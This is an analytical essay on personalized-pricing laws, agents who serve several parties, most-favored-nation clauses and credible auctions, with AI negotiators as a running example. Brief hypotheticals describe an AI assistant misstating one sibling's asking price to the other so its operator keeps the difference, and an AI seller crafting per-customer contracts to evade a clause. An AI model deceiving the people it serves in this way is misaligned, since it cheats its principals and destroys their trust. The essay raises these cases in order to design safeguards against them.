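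According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, the FTC would not accept a notice that merely called a price "specially selected". It would probably accept a notice that the price was based on the buyer's willingness to pay, as estimated from past purchases through the same account. But a buyer who values the item at 100 already knows what she would pay. She doesn't know the other two prices, and even the fuller notice would not include them.

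The European Union has had a similar duty since May 2022. Its Consumer Rights Directive, as amended in 2019, requires traders selling online or away from their premises to tell consumers, before a contract binds them, if automated decision-making personalized the price. Traders do not have to explain which data they used or how. The duty does not cover prices that change only with market demand.

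Connecticut has required disclosure of some kinds of personalized algorithmic pricing since 1 October 2026, according to Mondaq. The New York City Council went further on 12 November 2026, when it passed a bill containing a general ban on personalized pricing. Under the bill, a business that gives personalized discounts must let consumers ask what personal data it considered in setting a price, and how, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). The mayor had said he would sign the bill, which takes effect a year after he does.

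| Rule | When the duty applies | What the seller must tell the buyer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State notice | An algorithm uses the buyer's personal data to set the price | The fixed sentence | Up to $1,000 per violation, after a warning |
| FTC draft | Buyers reasonably expect a price that ignores their data | That the price is personal, the basis for it and the types of data | None of its own; the FTC would enforce existing law |
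| EU directive | Automated decision-making personalizes the price | That it did so | Set by each member state |
| New York City bill | A buyer asks about a personalized price or discount | Which personal data the business considered, and how | Up to $1,000 per violation |

### What a buyer can do with a notice

In its press release on the draft, the FTC suggests that informed consumers might browse privately, hide their location or avoid retailers that personalize prices. This is a prediction and does not show that consumers actually do these things.

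A notice is most useful to a buyer who can buy elsewhere. Suppose a buyer who values an item at 100 sees a price of 90, and checking other shops would take time and trouble she values at 5. If she assumes that everyone pays 90, she doesn't check. A notice might make her think there is a one-in-four chance of finding the item elsewhere for 60. Checking is then worth 7.50 on average, so she checks. If she puts the chance at one in ten, checking is worth only 3 and the notice changes nothing. It also changes nothing if every shop shows the same notice, because she no longer learns which shops to avoid.

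Hiding data only partly protects buyers. In the earlier example, one kind of purchase record raised the seller's best offer from 69 to 99. If every buyer hides their records, the seller goes back to 69. But if only the buyers with that kind of record hide it, the seller can treat a missing record as a sign of a high value and charge 99 anyway. Private browsing also doesn't hide what a buyer reveals in conversation, where a good negotiator would learn the most.

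Notices might work better when software does the shopping. An AI shopping agent could check ten other sellers whenever it saw the required notice, at almost no cost. But the New York law requires lettering that the average consumer can easily see, which makes little sense if no person sees the offer. Swant (2026) reported in *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws* that it was unclear whether the law covers deals between agents. Neither the state senator who sponsored the law nor the attorney general's office clarified the point.

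### Notices or bans

Most of the state bills introduced in 2025 and early 2026 would prohibit personalized prices instead of requiring a notice, according to another Mondaq article, from March 2026. Two states have enacted such bans for food. New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act, signed on 23 July 2026, covers grocery retailers and delivery platforms. Maryland's ban, which applies to food retailers, took effect on 1 October.

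New York's legislature passed a much broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by late November and had until the end of the year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More*. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would remove the 2025 law's required sentence and ban the practice itself. A first violation would cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $20,000, and the court could order the business to repay customers. Only the attorney general could sue, because legislators removed a provision that would have let consumers do so.

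In *Governor Hochul*, a Bronx Times opinion article urging the governor to sign, the bill's sponsors write that ZipRecruiter's profits rose by 84% when it used data on location, industry and benefits. This is a poor example for two reasons. Dubé and Misra estimated a gain of 19% over the best single price, so most of the 84% probably comes from replacing a $99 price that was too low for nearly everyone. ZipRecruiter's customers were also employers, and the bill protects only people who buy for personal, family or household use.

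A better argument for a ban is that it brings back the single price of 70, at which the buyer with a value of 100 keeps 30, while a notice leaves the three tailored prices in place. The FTC draft also concludes, from what it calls limited research, that consumers are less likely to gain as personalized pricing becomes more sophisticated, which makes the case for a ban stronger when the negotiator is very good.

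The drawback is that the buyer with a value of 40 goes without. The New York bill partly avoids this by allowing discounts for broad groups that customers say they belong to, such as seniors or teachers. If the third buyer is a teacher and the other two are not, the seller can charge 70 and offer teachers a price of 40. The seller then makes 180, the first buyer still keeps 30, and all three buy.

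Business groups want to keep more discounts than that. In *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), the Business Council of New York State agrees that companies shouldn't use personal data to charge someone more than the standard price, but objects to a ban on using it to charge them less. Allowing these discounts would permit nearly everything the ban is meant to stop. The seller can post a standard price of 100 and privately give the other two buyers discounts of 30 and 60. The buyers again pay 100, 70 and 40, and none of them pays more than the standard price.

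The bill blocks this by requiring a business to publish the conditions for a custom discount and give it uniformly to everyone who meets them. Of these pricing rules, this one comes closest to revealing what others pay, since a buyer who reads the conditions can work out what a teacher or a regular customer would be charged. The bill also limits screening. According to a memo from the attorney general's office, cited in WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* (2026), stores could still send coupons for things a family often buys, but could not offer a discount to get a customer to complete a purchase already in their cart. Such a discount is a small version of the falling offers described earlier. The head of a grocers' association told WXXI News that his members would stop offering loyalty programs under the bill. That may be partly a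 bargaining position, but the word "uniformly" leaves stores some legal risk.

Notices may be easier to defend in court than bans. A federal court upheld New York's required sentence as "plainly factual", according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that a federal court blocked New York's ban on setting rents by algorithm, treating pricing recommendations as commercial speech. They think parts of the New York City bill could be challenged on the same grounds.

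Neither approach covers most of the negotiations considered so far, because these rules apply only to individuals who are buying. The hospitals buying stents and the retailer's two hundred suppliers are businesses, and Anna and Ben are individuals selling to the landlord. The FTC draft has another gap because it depends on what people expect, and someone who haggles with an AI seller presumably expects the price to depend on how the haggling goes. If tailored prices became normal everywhere, the FTC's duty would cover little, although a seller that lied about the basis of a price could still be breaking the law.

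### When one agent serves both sides

Rules for professionals who act for several people are older and deal more directly with what one side may learn about the other. These professionals are lawyers who represent several clients in one matter, real-estate agents who act for both buyer and seller (dual agents), and mediators who meet each side alone.

The table uses the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, California's law on dual agents, and the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators. Most US states have adopted the Model Rules with changes, and three American professional bodies issued the Model Standards in 2005.

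| | Must share | Keeps back | Must not misstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer with joint clients | Anything important to the shared matter, with every client | From a joint client, only what the clients have agreed to keep separate | Important facts, to clients or outsiders |
| Dual agent | That the agent acts for both sides, and known facts that materially affect the property's value | Each side's finances, motives and bargaining position, unless that side gives permission | Facts about the property or the deal |
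| Mediator | Any conflict of interest | Whatever a party says in a private session, unless that party consents to sharing it | Any important fact |

The lawyers' rules include a duty to disclose other people's offers. If a defendant offers a package to settle the claims of several clients who share a lawyer, that lawyer can't take part unless each client agrees in writing, after learning about all the claims and what each of the others will pay or receive. In the example with two plaintiffs, both would see a package that gave one slightly more than $1 and the other almost nothing, and either could refuse it. The rules also bar a lawyer from representing both sides of a negotiation if their interests are fundamentally opposed.

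The ban on misstatements doesn't usually cover claims to the other side about the price a client would accept, because under the notes to the Model Rules these ordinarily aren't statements of material fact. A lawyer can therefore usually tell an opponent that a client won't take less than 50 when the client would take 40. A similar exception for an AI negotiator would let it bluff about its own reservation value, but not falsely claim that Ben has signed.

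Dual agents, who represent both buyer and seller, have a different weakness. Suppose a seller would take 400,000 for a house and the buyer would pay 450,000, and both have told the agent so. The agent can't pass on either figure without permission, but on a 5% commission earns 2,500 more if the house sells for 450,000 than if it sells for 400,000. Steering the buyer toward a higher price would breach the agent's duty of loyalty to the buyer, but it would be very hard to prove because the agent can do it without revealing either figure.

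The mediators' standards address this with a rule that mediators should not accept a fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement. A mediator who follows it may learn both parties' reservation values but earns no more by steering the settlement toward either one.

### A model for an AI with several principals

These rules would differ for an AI, as in the case of the two siblings who asked one assistant to settle who gets their parents' house. Say the sister wants to keep the house and would pay her brother up to 180,000 for his half, while he would accept 120,000.

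If the assistant follows the joint lawyer's rule, it has to tell each sibling what the other has said. The brother will foresee an offer of about 120,000 and keep his figure to himself. The rule stops the assistant from playing the siblings against each other, but it also makes a good price for them hard to find. Under the dual agent's rule, the siblings can speak freely, but an operator who took 2% of the price would earn 1,200 more if the assistant settled on 180,000 rather than 120,000.

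The mediator's rule suits the siblings better. The assistant can hear both figures in private, propose 150,000 and ask each sibling for a confidential yes or no. It announces a deal only if both say yes, so a sibling who refuses doesn't learn how the other answered. The assistant still has a lot of power, because the siblings would also both accept 125,000 or 175,000. A fixed formula, such as the midpoint of the two figures, would limit that power but give both siblings a reason to exaggerate. If he claimed to need 160,000 and she claimed she could pay only 140,000, they would lose a deal that suits them both.

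An AI that serves several people should probably keep reservation values secret and take no result-based fees, as a mediator must, and share offers with everyone it serves, as a joint lawyer must. These duties are compatible because an offer doesn't contain a client's reservation value. If Anna and Ben used the same assistant to deal with the landlord, it could show both of them every offer without revealing the least each would take. If it also had to treat the two leases as a package, either tenant could use a veto to stop the demolition.

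The mediators' standards forbid a mediator to "knowingly" misrepresent an important fact. That wording would need changing, because it is hard to say what an AI system knows. It would be simpler to hold the operator responsible for any false statement about another party's offer or signature. Someone would still have to discover the false statement, and the secrecy that protects the brother's figure also stops his sister from reading what the assistant told him.

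## Most-favored-nation clauses

Notices and disclosure duties determine what a party learns, but a most-favored-nation (MFN) clause determines the terms it gets.

The name comes from trade treaties. Suppose a country cuts its tariff on one neighbor's wheat from 20% to 10% in exchange for a similar favor, and later cuts it to zero for another neighbor. The 10% rate is now worth much less, because the competing wheat comes in free. With a most-favored-nation (MFN) clause, both neighbors would pay nothing. *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT/WTO* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies how a later deal between two governments can erode what a third has already won. It finds that MFN treatment protects the third government if governments also follow reciprocity, the principle that they exchange concessions of equal value.

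### What sets the clause off

Most clauses apply only when another party signs a better deal, so the negotiator owes nothing for a better offer that nobody accepts. The drafter also has to decide whether the clause applies retroactively. If it does, a party that has already paid gets a refund when somebody else gets a lower price. If it doesn't, the party gets the lower price only on its next purchase, which doesn't help someone who buys once.

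Suppose all three buyers in the price example have a retroactive clause. The seller sells to the first buyer for 100. It can sell to the second for 70, but then owes the first a refund of 30, so the second sale adds only 40. Selling to the third for 40 would require 60 in refunds, 30 to each of the others, so the seller stops after two sales, and both buyers end up paying 70.

The outcome is the same as under a single price. The buyer with a value of 100 regains a surplus of 30, but total surplus falls from 210 to 170 because the buyer with a value of 40 no longer buys. If the clause were not retroactive, the seller could charge 100 on Monday, 70 on Tuesday and 40 on Wednesday without owing anyone a refund, provided the buyers didn't wait.

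The clause makes the seller's knowledge of each buyer worth much less, because the seller can't charge them different prices. It only needs to know how many buyers there are at each value, which an ordinary firm can often find out. The clause doesn't prevent persuasion, though. If the seller convinces the buyer who values the item at 70 that it is worth 85, it can charge both buyers 85 and collect 170.

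The result also depends on who has the clause:

| Who has the clause | Prices paid (buyers valuing the item at 100, 70, 40) | Seller gets | Buyers keep | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100, 70, 40 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the buyer with a value of 40 | 100, 70, 40 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the buyer with a value of 70 | 100, 40, 40 | 180 | 30 | 0 |
| Only the buyer with a value of 100 | 40, 70, 40 | 150 | 60 | 0 |
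| Everyone | 70, 70, no sale | 140 | 30 | 40 |

The buyers as a group do best when only the buyer who values the item most has a clause. The seller then gains by selling to the buyer with a value of 40 and giving one refund, whereas two refunds would cost more than that sale brings in. A seller is unlikely to volunteer that arrangement, but it would readily give a clause to the buyer with a value of 40, who already has the lowest price, and might advertise it.

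A $1 price cut costs the seller $1 if only one buyer gets it, but $1,000 if a thousand buyers have the clause and each has bought one item. The employer who refused a raise that nine colleagues would see was in the same position. An MFN clause makes such a refusal credible even when people can't see each other's terms, as long as they believe the negotiator will honor the clause.

### Clauses that protect a sales channel

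People also use the name for platform parity clauses, which do something rather different. *E Commerce and Pricing Concerns* (2015) explains that online travel agents have required hotels to give them conditions at least as good as those available anywhere else, whether from the hotel itself or from another agent. The agent usually isn't buying the room, but wants to prevent anyone from undercutting the price on its site.

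Suppose a hotel lists a room at 100 through an agent that takes a fee of 15. The hotel and the guest would both be better off if the hotel sold the room for 90 on its own site, but the clause forbids it. If the agent raises its fee to 25, the hotel can't raise the price only on the agent's site and let guests book elsewhere. It has to raise the price everywhere or absorb the increase. Boik and Corts (2016), in *The Effects of Platform Most-Favored-Nation Clauses on Competition and Entry*, find that these clauses typically raise both platform fees and retail prices, and discourage cheaper rivals from entering.

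One argument for these clauses is that an agent spends money attracting guests and loses it if they look at the hotel on its site and then book directly. But that argument is about protecting the agent's investment, not the guest. Carlton and Winter (2018) distinguish MFN clauses by whose contract they restrict. A conventional clause restricts what a supplier may offer its other customers, while this "vertical" kind restricts the terms between a retailer and consumers. Their main example is a credit card company's rule that shops can't charge more to customers who pay with its card.

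Evidence that parity clauses raise prices is therefore only weak evidence that a clause protecting Anna and Ben would raise them too. A regulator who wants to require one kind and ban the other would have to define both carefully.

### Anna and Ben with a clause

Suppose the law entitles each tenant to the best terms the landlord has agreed with the other. Offers of 10 to Anna and 2 to Ben no longer work, because the landlord would owe Ben another 8. The landlord would now have to pay 20 to guarantee their consent, as under the ban on unequal offers that Segal examined, and so gives up.

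But the clause sets no minimum. The landlord can offer each tenant 2 and tell each that the other has already signed. If both believe it, both sign, and the landlord gets the house for 4. Neither can claim anything under the clause, since nobody got more than 2.

Posting each signature in the hall as it happens would expose this lie. The two rules work better together than either does alone, because without the clause the landlord could still pay one tenant 10 and the other 2, even if signatures were posted.

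The effect of an MFN clause still depends on whom it covers. An ordinary clause is a term in a signed contract, so it protects only people who have signed. The landlord can still threaten Anna that if she refuses 2, it will buy Ben's lease for 10 and then offer her 2 again. A worse deal for Anna wouldn't trigger Ben's clause, and Anna would have no clause of her own, so the threat works as before and both tenants sign for 2. If the clause also covers tenants who haven't signed, buying Ben's lease for 10 would oblige the landlord to offer Anna 10 as well, so the threat would no longer work.

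The landlord's remaining option is to make a prediction, telling each tenant, without mentioning signatures, that the other is sure to sign eventually. A tenant who thinks the chance of that is one half will accept 6, and paying both tenants 6 complies with the clause.

A right to wait would deal with this. Suppose that after one tenant signs, the other has a week to accept the same terms. Anna then has no reason to sign first for less than 10. If Ben never signs, she keeps a lease worth 10, and if he does, she can take the same terms. The same is true for Ben. The right also defeats the landlord's promise of 10.01 to a tenant who signs alone and 2.01 to each if both sign. Once one tenant signs, the other is better off accepting 2.01 than keeping a lease worth 2, so the first to sign can expect only 2.01.

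| Rules | What the tenants end up with in total |
|---|---|
| Clause only, and each tenant believes the other has signed | 4 |
| Clause only, and each tenant expects the other to stay | 20 (the house stays up) |
| Clause for tenants who have signed, signatures posted, landlord approaches them in turn | 4 |
| Clause for everyone, signatures posted, a week to accept the same terms | 20 (the house stays up) |

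These rules would still allow the demolition if the site were worth 25.

### When the better deal is useless to the other party

An MFN clause might also seem to solve the supplier's problem in the wine example. There, a supplier that has sold six crates to one shop gains by secretly selling more than six to the other. If the first shop could claim any better deal the other shop got, perhaps the supplier wouldn't offer one.

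McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, show that nondiscrimination clauses generally can't stop a supplier from giving one shop a deal that hurts another, even when the shops are identical, because a contract has more than one term. The supplier can offer the second shop a lower price for each extra crate with a larger payment overall, a combination the first shop won't want.

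Suppose the first shop has paid 72 for its six crates, and the supplier then sells the second shop nine crates for 80. As before, the first shop's wine now brings in only 54, a loss of 18. Its clause lets it switch to the second shop's contract, but eighteen crates would then be on sale at 6 each, and the shop would take in 54 and lose 26, so it keeps its original contract. The supplier has collected 152, more than the 144 it would have made by keeping its word, even though both shops had access to the same contract.

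A clause that compares the price per crate instead of the whole contract works better here. The second shop pays about 8.90 a crate, so the first shop could claim that price and owe about 53 instead of 72 for its six crates. The supplier would collect about 133 in total, less than 144, so it leaves the second shop at six crates. Wine drinkers then pay 12 a crate instead of the 8 they pay when the supplier can't commit itself. *Exclusivity Clauses and Best Price Policies in Input Markets* (DeGraba and Postlewaite, 1992) had already discussed best-price promises as a way for a supplier to overcome this commitment problem.

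In a 2004 comment, Marx and Shaffer disputed the 1994 result. They argued that the clause can curb opportunism when the supplier signs up the firms one after another, because it changes which later deals are worth making. Suppose the first shop signs for no wine, but with the right to copy the second shop's contract. If the supplier sells the second shop six crates for 72, the first shop copies the deal and the supplier makes 144. If it sells nine, either the first shop copies and the wine is worth only 54 to each shop, or it doesn't and the supplier gets at most 135. The supplier can't exploit the first shop because that shop hasn't paid anything yet.

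McAfee and Schwartz (2004) replied in the two-page *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*. The disagreement concerns a version of the model in which the supplier makes one offer to each firm in turn, so only the early firms have anything to fear. McAfee and Schwartz had themselves pointed out this limitation in 1994. In practice, every firm worries that the supplier will go back to its rivals. In the example, the supplier could wait until the second shop had paid for its six crates and then offer the first shop nine.

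*Opportunism in Vertical Contracting* (Do and Miklós-Thal, 2022) models this problem with a supplier that gets chances to renegotiate with each of two shops at random times, forever. The supplier exploits the shops less if it is patient and if the chances come often, because a shop that has been exploited will pay less the next time it negotiates. The problem can arise without secrecy. An AI supplier that could renegotiate every day would presumably have less need for a most-favored-nation clause to make its promises believable. But when both shops renegotiate equally often, some opportunism remains no matter how often they do it.

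This literature implies that a right to take another party's whole contract does little for a negotiating party if that contract wouldn't suit them. Such a right would help Anna and Ben more than it helps the shops, because Anna and Ben are each selling one lease for one sum of money.

### How a clause can raise prices

A retroactive clause punishes the seller for cutting its price, and that is sometimes exactly what the seller wants.

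Suppose thirty buyers, ten at each of the usual values of 100, 70 and 40, lose nothing by waiting. Without a clause, they all hold out until the price reaches 40, so the seller makes 1,200 and the buyers keep 900 in surplus. If every buyer has a retroactive clause, waiting is pointless, because anyone who pays 70 today will be refunded the difference if the price falls. The twenty buyers who value the product at 70 or more therefore buy now. Cutting the price to 40 would then bring in 400 from the other ten but cost 600 in refunds, so the seller never cuts it. The seller makes 1,400, the buyers keep 300, and the ten people who would have bought at 40 get nothing. Each buyer was right to accept the clause, but the clauses left the buyers as a group 600 worse off.

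Most-favored-nation clauses can also weaken price competition between rival sellers. Cooper (1986), in *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion*, considers firms that promise to refund past customers the difference if they later cut their prices. Suppose a firm sold 200 units last year at 10 and expects to sell 50 this year at the same price. If it cut its price to 9, it could sell 70 and raise this year's revenue from 500 to 630. But it would owe last year's customers 200 in refunds, more than the 130 it gained, so it keeps its price at 10. Its rival can see this and has less reason to keep its own price down. Cooper shows that a firm may gain from making the promise even if its rival doesn't make one.

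An FTC official said in a speech that these clauses can weaken competition by helping rivals coordinate, raising a rival's costs, or making each firm less eager to compete. The US Justice Department sued Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan in 2010 over the effect on rivals' costs. It alleged that the insurer's contracts required some hospitals to charge competing insurers as much as 40% more than they charged Blue Cross. However, the Justice Department has explained in a paper on contracts of this type that policy makers generally avoid blanket rules, because such contracts can make a product cheaper to deliver as well as shut out an efficient competitor.

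The best-known measurement comes from Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. From 1991, makers of brand-name drugs had to give Medicaid a rebate large enough to match the best price they gave most other buyers, so a company that gave a hospital a deep discount had to give it to Medicaid too. In *The Strategic Response by Pharmaceutical Firms to the Medicaid Most-Favored-Customer Rules* (1997), Scott Morton found that prices of brand-name drugs with generic competitors rose by 4% on average, while prices of drugs still under patent didn't rise significantly. Generic firms raised their prices more in markets with fewer sellers, which fits Cooper's idea that rivals respond to a firm that has lost its reason to discount.

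An increase of 4% is modest, and Medicaid got its rebate, but buyers outside the program bore the cost. That is a reason to ask who else buys from the negotiator before giving any one party a most-favored-nation clause.

MFN clauses can harm sellers in the same way. Suppose a meatpacker needs 100 cattle a week and has contracts for 60 of them at the highest price in that week's cash market. If the packer bids 1 more per animal for the other 40, it pays 100 more in total instead of 40, so it bids less. Xia and Sexton (2004) analyze such contracts in the US cattle industry and find that they harm ranchers as a group. Yet ranchers may sign them for little or no extra money, because one rancher's signature barely changes the market price and the contract guarantees that rancher the week's highest price. This is close to divide and conquer, with the MFN clause inducing each rancher to sign.

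### Clauses in settlements

Defendants facing many lawsuits often agree to a most-favored-nation clause, which promises plaintiffs who settle early that their payments will be raised to match any larger settlement reached later. Suppose a defendant has settled with 99 plaintiffs for 1,000 each, and the last one asks for 1,500. A trial would cost the defendant 5,000, so without the clause it would pay the 1,500. With the clause, it would also have to pay the other 99 plaintiffs 500 more each, a total of 49,500, so it refuses.

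The title of Spier's 2003 article on these clauses, *"Tied to the Mast"*, compares the defendant to Ulysses, who had himself bound so he couldn't give in to the Sirens. Plaintiffs who know later offers won't be better have no reason to hold out, and early settlement saves everyone legal costs. But a plaintiff whose injuries are worse than the others' may have to go to trial to get a fair sum.

In Daughety and Reinganum's *Exploiting Future Settlements* (2004), a most-favored-nation (MFN) clause gives a plaintiff who settles early a stake in later negotiations that the plaintiff doesn't take part in. The clause can benefit that plaintiff and the defendant at a later plaintiff's expense. A party that gets an MFN clause from a negotiator should therefore ask how it affects people who haven't signed yet, and a party without one should ask how many others do.

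### The US drug-price deals

The largest current experiment with the MFN idea is in drug pricing. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to align US drug prices with those in other wealthy countries. Drug companies are in the negotiator's position because they negotiate separately with each country and keep the real prices confidential. The United States is in the position of a party demanding an MFN clause for itself.

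On 31 August 2026 the administration announced agreements with nine mid-sized companies, bringing the total to 26 (Semuels, *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices*, 2026). The 26 companies make up 89% of the market for brand-name drugs (National Law Review, *Pharmaceutical Policy in Motion Continued*, 2026). In return for the agreements, they get relief from tariffs and from future price rules. The latest nine deals appear to cover only Medicaid, which already paid the lowest prices of any US buyer.

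According to Swissinfo's *Pharma pushes for higher European drug prices, Trump or no Trump*, the voluntary Medicaid program GENEROUS sets the most-favored-nation price at the second-lowest net price among eight countries, adjusted for income per person. A separate program for some drugs in Medicare, which insures older Americans, is mandatory, but companies in GENEROUS are exempt, which leaves only four companies subject to it. The Medicare program's estimated savings by 2032 have dropped from $11.9 billion to $440 million.

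Most of the contracts are still secret. Public Citizen, a consumer group, went to court to get two of them, with Eli Lilly and Pfizer, and published them in September 2026 with many passages blacked out. Lilly's contract excludes its best-selling weight-loss and diabetes drugs, Zepbound and Mounjaro, from some of the discounts, according to Common Dreams' *Secret Trump Drug Deals Reveal Perks for Big Pharma, Uncertainty for Patients* (2026). The contract also lets Lilly stop supplying a drug to a country in some circumstances, after which that country's price no longer counts.

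A company would want that option because leaving a low-price country can raise its MFN price. Suppose the adjusted prices in the eight countries are 40, 50, 60, 60, 65, 70, 70 and 80. The MFN price is the second-lowest, which is 50. If the company leaves the country that pays 40, the MFN price rises to 60. A company that sells ten million doses a year to Medicaid then gains 100 million a year, so leaving is worthwhile if the country brought in less than that. The patients there are in the same position as the buyer with a value of 40.

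Amgen withdrew a cholesterol drug from Denmark in February 2026 out of concern that the Danish price would carry over to the US, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's Plan to Lower Drug Prices in U.S.* The same article cites figures from GlobalData, a market-research firm, that new drug launches across Europe were 27% lower in the 17 months after the US pricing policy began than in the 17 months before. Other causes are possible, but approvals held steady over the period, so a lack of new drugs doesn't seem to explain the drop. In a survey reported by Swissinfo, Swiss drug companies said they had held back seven of 22 new medicines from the country's insurance list because of the policy. The industry has an interest in giving that answer, since it is lobbying for higher European prices.

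Pfizer's contract goes beyond an ordinary MFN clause. It requires Pfizer to give the US health department part of the extra revenue the company earns from higher prices abroad, according to Business Standard's *Pfizer to share higher overseas drug revenue with US health agency*. The contract's stated purpose for the money is to lower costs to US patients and taxpayers, but the party with the clause still earns money when the other parties get worse terms.

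Popular weight-loss and infertility drugs became cheaper in 2026 under the deals, according to Hindustan Times. National Law Review warns, however, that Medicare's price negotiations make it hard to say how much of any general fall in prices is due to MFN pricing. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *With MFN now embedded in pharma, execs see little impact* say the tariff deals expire in December 2028, and they expect the new Democratic Congress to investigate how the administration negotiated them.

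### Complying in form

A negotiator bound by an MFN clause will look for deals that the clause doesn't cover. Lawyers have long done this. In 1904 Germany set a low tariff for brown or dappled cattle that were raised at least 300 meters above sea level and spent a month each year grazing above 800 meters. The tariff named no country, but flat countries such as Denmark could hardly benefit from it.

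The seller in the price example can do something similar with bundles. It charges 70 for delivery to the door and 40 for collection from a depot next to the third buyer. If each of the other two would pay at least 30 to avoid the trip, neither will claim the cheaper contract. The seller makes 180, and so far this harms nobody. But if it can also find a contract at 70 that only the middle buyer would want, it can charge the first buyer 100 again and make 210 again. Few human sellers know their customers well enough to design such contracts. An AI system that had talked to each buyer at length might be able to, and writing a different contract for every customer would cost it almost nothing.

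The drafter can respond by having the clause compare contracts term by term, so that any buyer can claim the price of 40 with delivery included. This also stops the supplier's trick with the nine crates. However, some differences between contracts are justified. If delivery costs the seller 20, a buyer who collects ought to pay less. But a seller that would have to give everyone the collection price plus free delivery will stop offering collection, and every buyer will get the same standard contract, whether or not it suits them. McAfee and Schwartz suggest that the need to reassure firms may explain why franchise contracts are so uniform and change so little.

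Side benefits are harder to catch. The wine supplier can invoice the second shop at 12 a crate for its nine crates, 108 in all, and pay it 28 for displaying the bottles in the window. The invoice matches the first shop's price, but the second shop has paid only 80 on net. A clause can define the price as net of every payment and benefit, including those to related companies, and the formula in GENEROUS uses net prices. But if the display is worth something, someone has to decide how much. A negotiator that has a hundred dealings with the same firm can also put the favor in any of them, or be more generous next year. An auditor would have to read far more than one contract to check for this.

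A seller can also avoid a clause through timing, either by waiting for it to expire before cutting the price or by serving the buyers who value the item most before it takes effect. A long look-back period with refunds, say two years, makes this much harder. But it also strengthens the effect that Cooper described, because a firm whose costs have fallen would owe two years of refunds if it passed the saving on. A shorter period seems sensible where sellers compete and buyers purchase often. For a one-time sale such as a lease, the period can be long, because nobody needs the price to fall later.

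Refusing to deal is the only response that comparing terms cannot detect, as the Danish patients found. A drafter could add a duty to supply every party at the MFN price. That would help a country that could afford the price but that the company wanted to keep out of the formula. It would not help the third buyer, because the price would be 70 and the purchase is worth only 40 to that buyer.

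## What each party can detect from its own messages

A negotiator that talks to each party separately may be able to break an MFN clause without anyone noticing. Economists have studied what kinds of cheating an organizer in this position can hide, mostly in auctions, where the rules are precise enough to define cheating.

### A fake bid of 9

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) gives an example with bids of 10 and 5. The winner should pay 5, but only the auctioneer sees both bids, so it can pretend that the losing bid was 9 and charge 9. The winner can't detect this, because somebody might have bid 9.

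*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) models an auctioneer who promises to follow certain rules and then contacts the bidders one at a time, as if by telephone. Each bidder sees only their own messages, whether they won and what they paid. A departure from the rules is a "safe deviation" if everything each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation", meaning that the other bidders could have had values that would produce the same messages and result under the promised rules. The explanations for different bidders may contradict one another. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more on average than following the rules.

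This happens in practice. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mailed bid on every lot, even when it was well above the second-highest bid. They also describe a middleman who quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller asked for and keeps the difference. The siblings' assistant could do the same if the money passed through its operator's hands. If the brother asked for 120,000, the assistant could tell his sister he wanted 170,000, and the operator could keep the extra 50,000.

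An auctioneer can also cheat through entry fees. *Multi-item Non-truthful Auctions Achieve Good Revenue* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bidder who stands to gain $1,400 from an auction and then gets a bill for a $1,399 entry fee, supposedly calculated from the other bids. The bidder may well doubt that explanation but can't disprove it. This trick fails if the auctioneer has to post the fee before anyone bids.

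### The trilemma

Akbarpour and Li's main result is about an auctioneer who sells one item and wants as much revenue as possible. The bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, which meets a technical condition called regularity, and only the winner pays. Among the auctions that maximize expected revenue under these assumptions, none has all three of these properties:

- It is static, so each bidder sends one message without first learning anything about the other bids.
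- It is strategy-proof, so bidding according to one's true value is best whatever the others do.
- It is credible.

Any two can hold together, and each pair leads to a familiar auction with a suitable reserve price (the lowest price the auctioneer will accept).

| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price (the highest bidder pays their own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
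| Ascending (the price rises until one bidder is left) | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays their own bid and so already knows the price, which means the auctioneer gains nothing by lying about the other bids. The drawback is that bidders have to guess what others will bid. Someone who values the item at 10 must bid less than 10 to gain anything, and how much less depends on that guess.

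The ascending auction is credible for a different reason. The auctioneer doesn't know how high the remaining bidder will go, so inventing rival bids risks losing the sale. Suppose values between 0 and 10 are equally likely, bidding starts at the best reserve price, which is 5, and one bidder drops out immediately. The remaining bidder's value is 10, but the auctioneer knows only that it is at least 5. If the auctioneer invents bids until the price reaches 9, the bidder will still be there only one time in five, so the auctioneer earns 1.8 on average instead of a certain 5. Pushing the price to 6 earns 4.8 on average. In the second-price auction, the auctioneer had already seen the bid of 10, so it could charge 9 with no risk of losing the sale.

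This protection depends on the reserve price. If the auctioneer had promised to start at zero and the first bidder dropped out at 2, inventing bids up to 5 would earn about 3.1 on average, so the auctioneer would cheat.

### Sealed bids that everybody receives

Bidders can get around the trilemma with a cryptographic tool called a commitment. A bidder combines a bid with a random number to produce a code that hides the bid. Later the bidder reveals both numbers, and anyone can check that they match the code. Ferreira and Weinberg use commitments to run a second-price auction in two rounds. The auctioneer first collects the codes and forwards them to everyone. The bidders then reveal their bids, so the auctioneer can no longer invent the 9 after seeing the 10.

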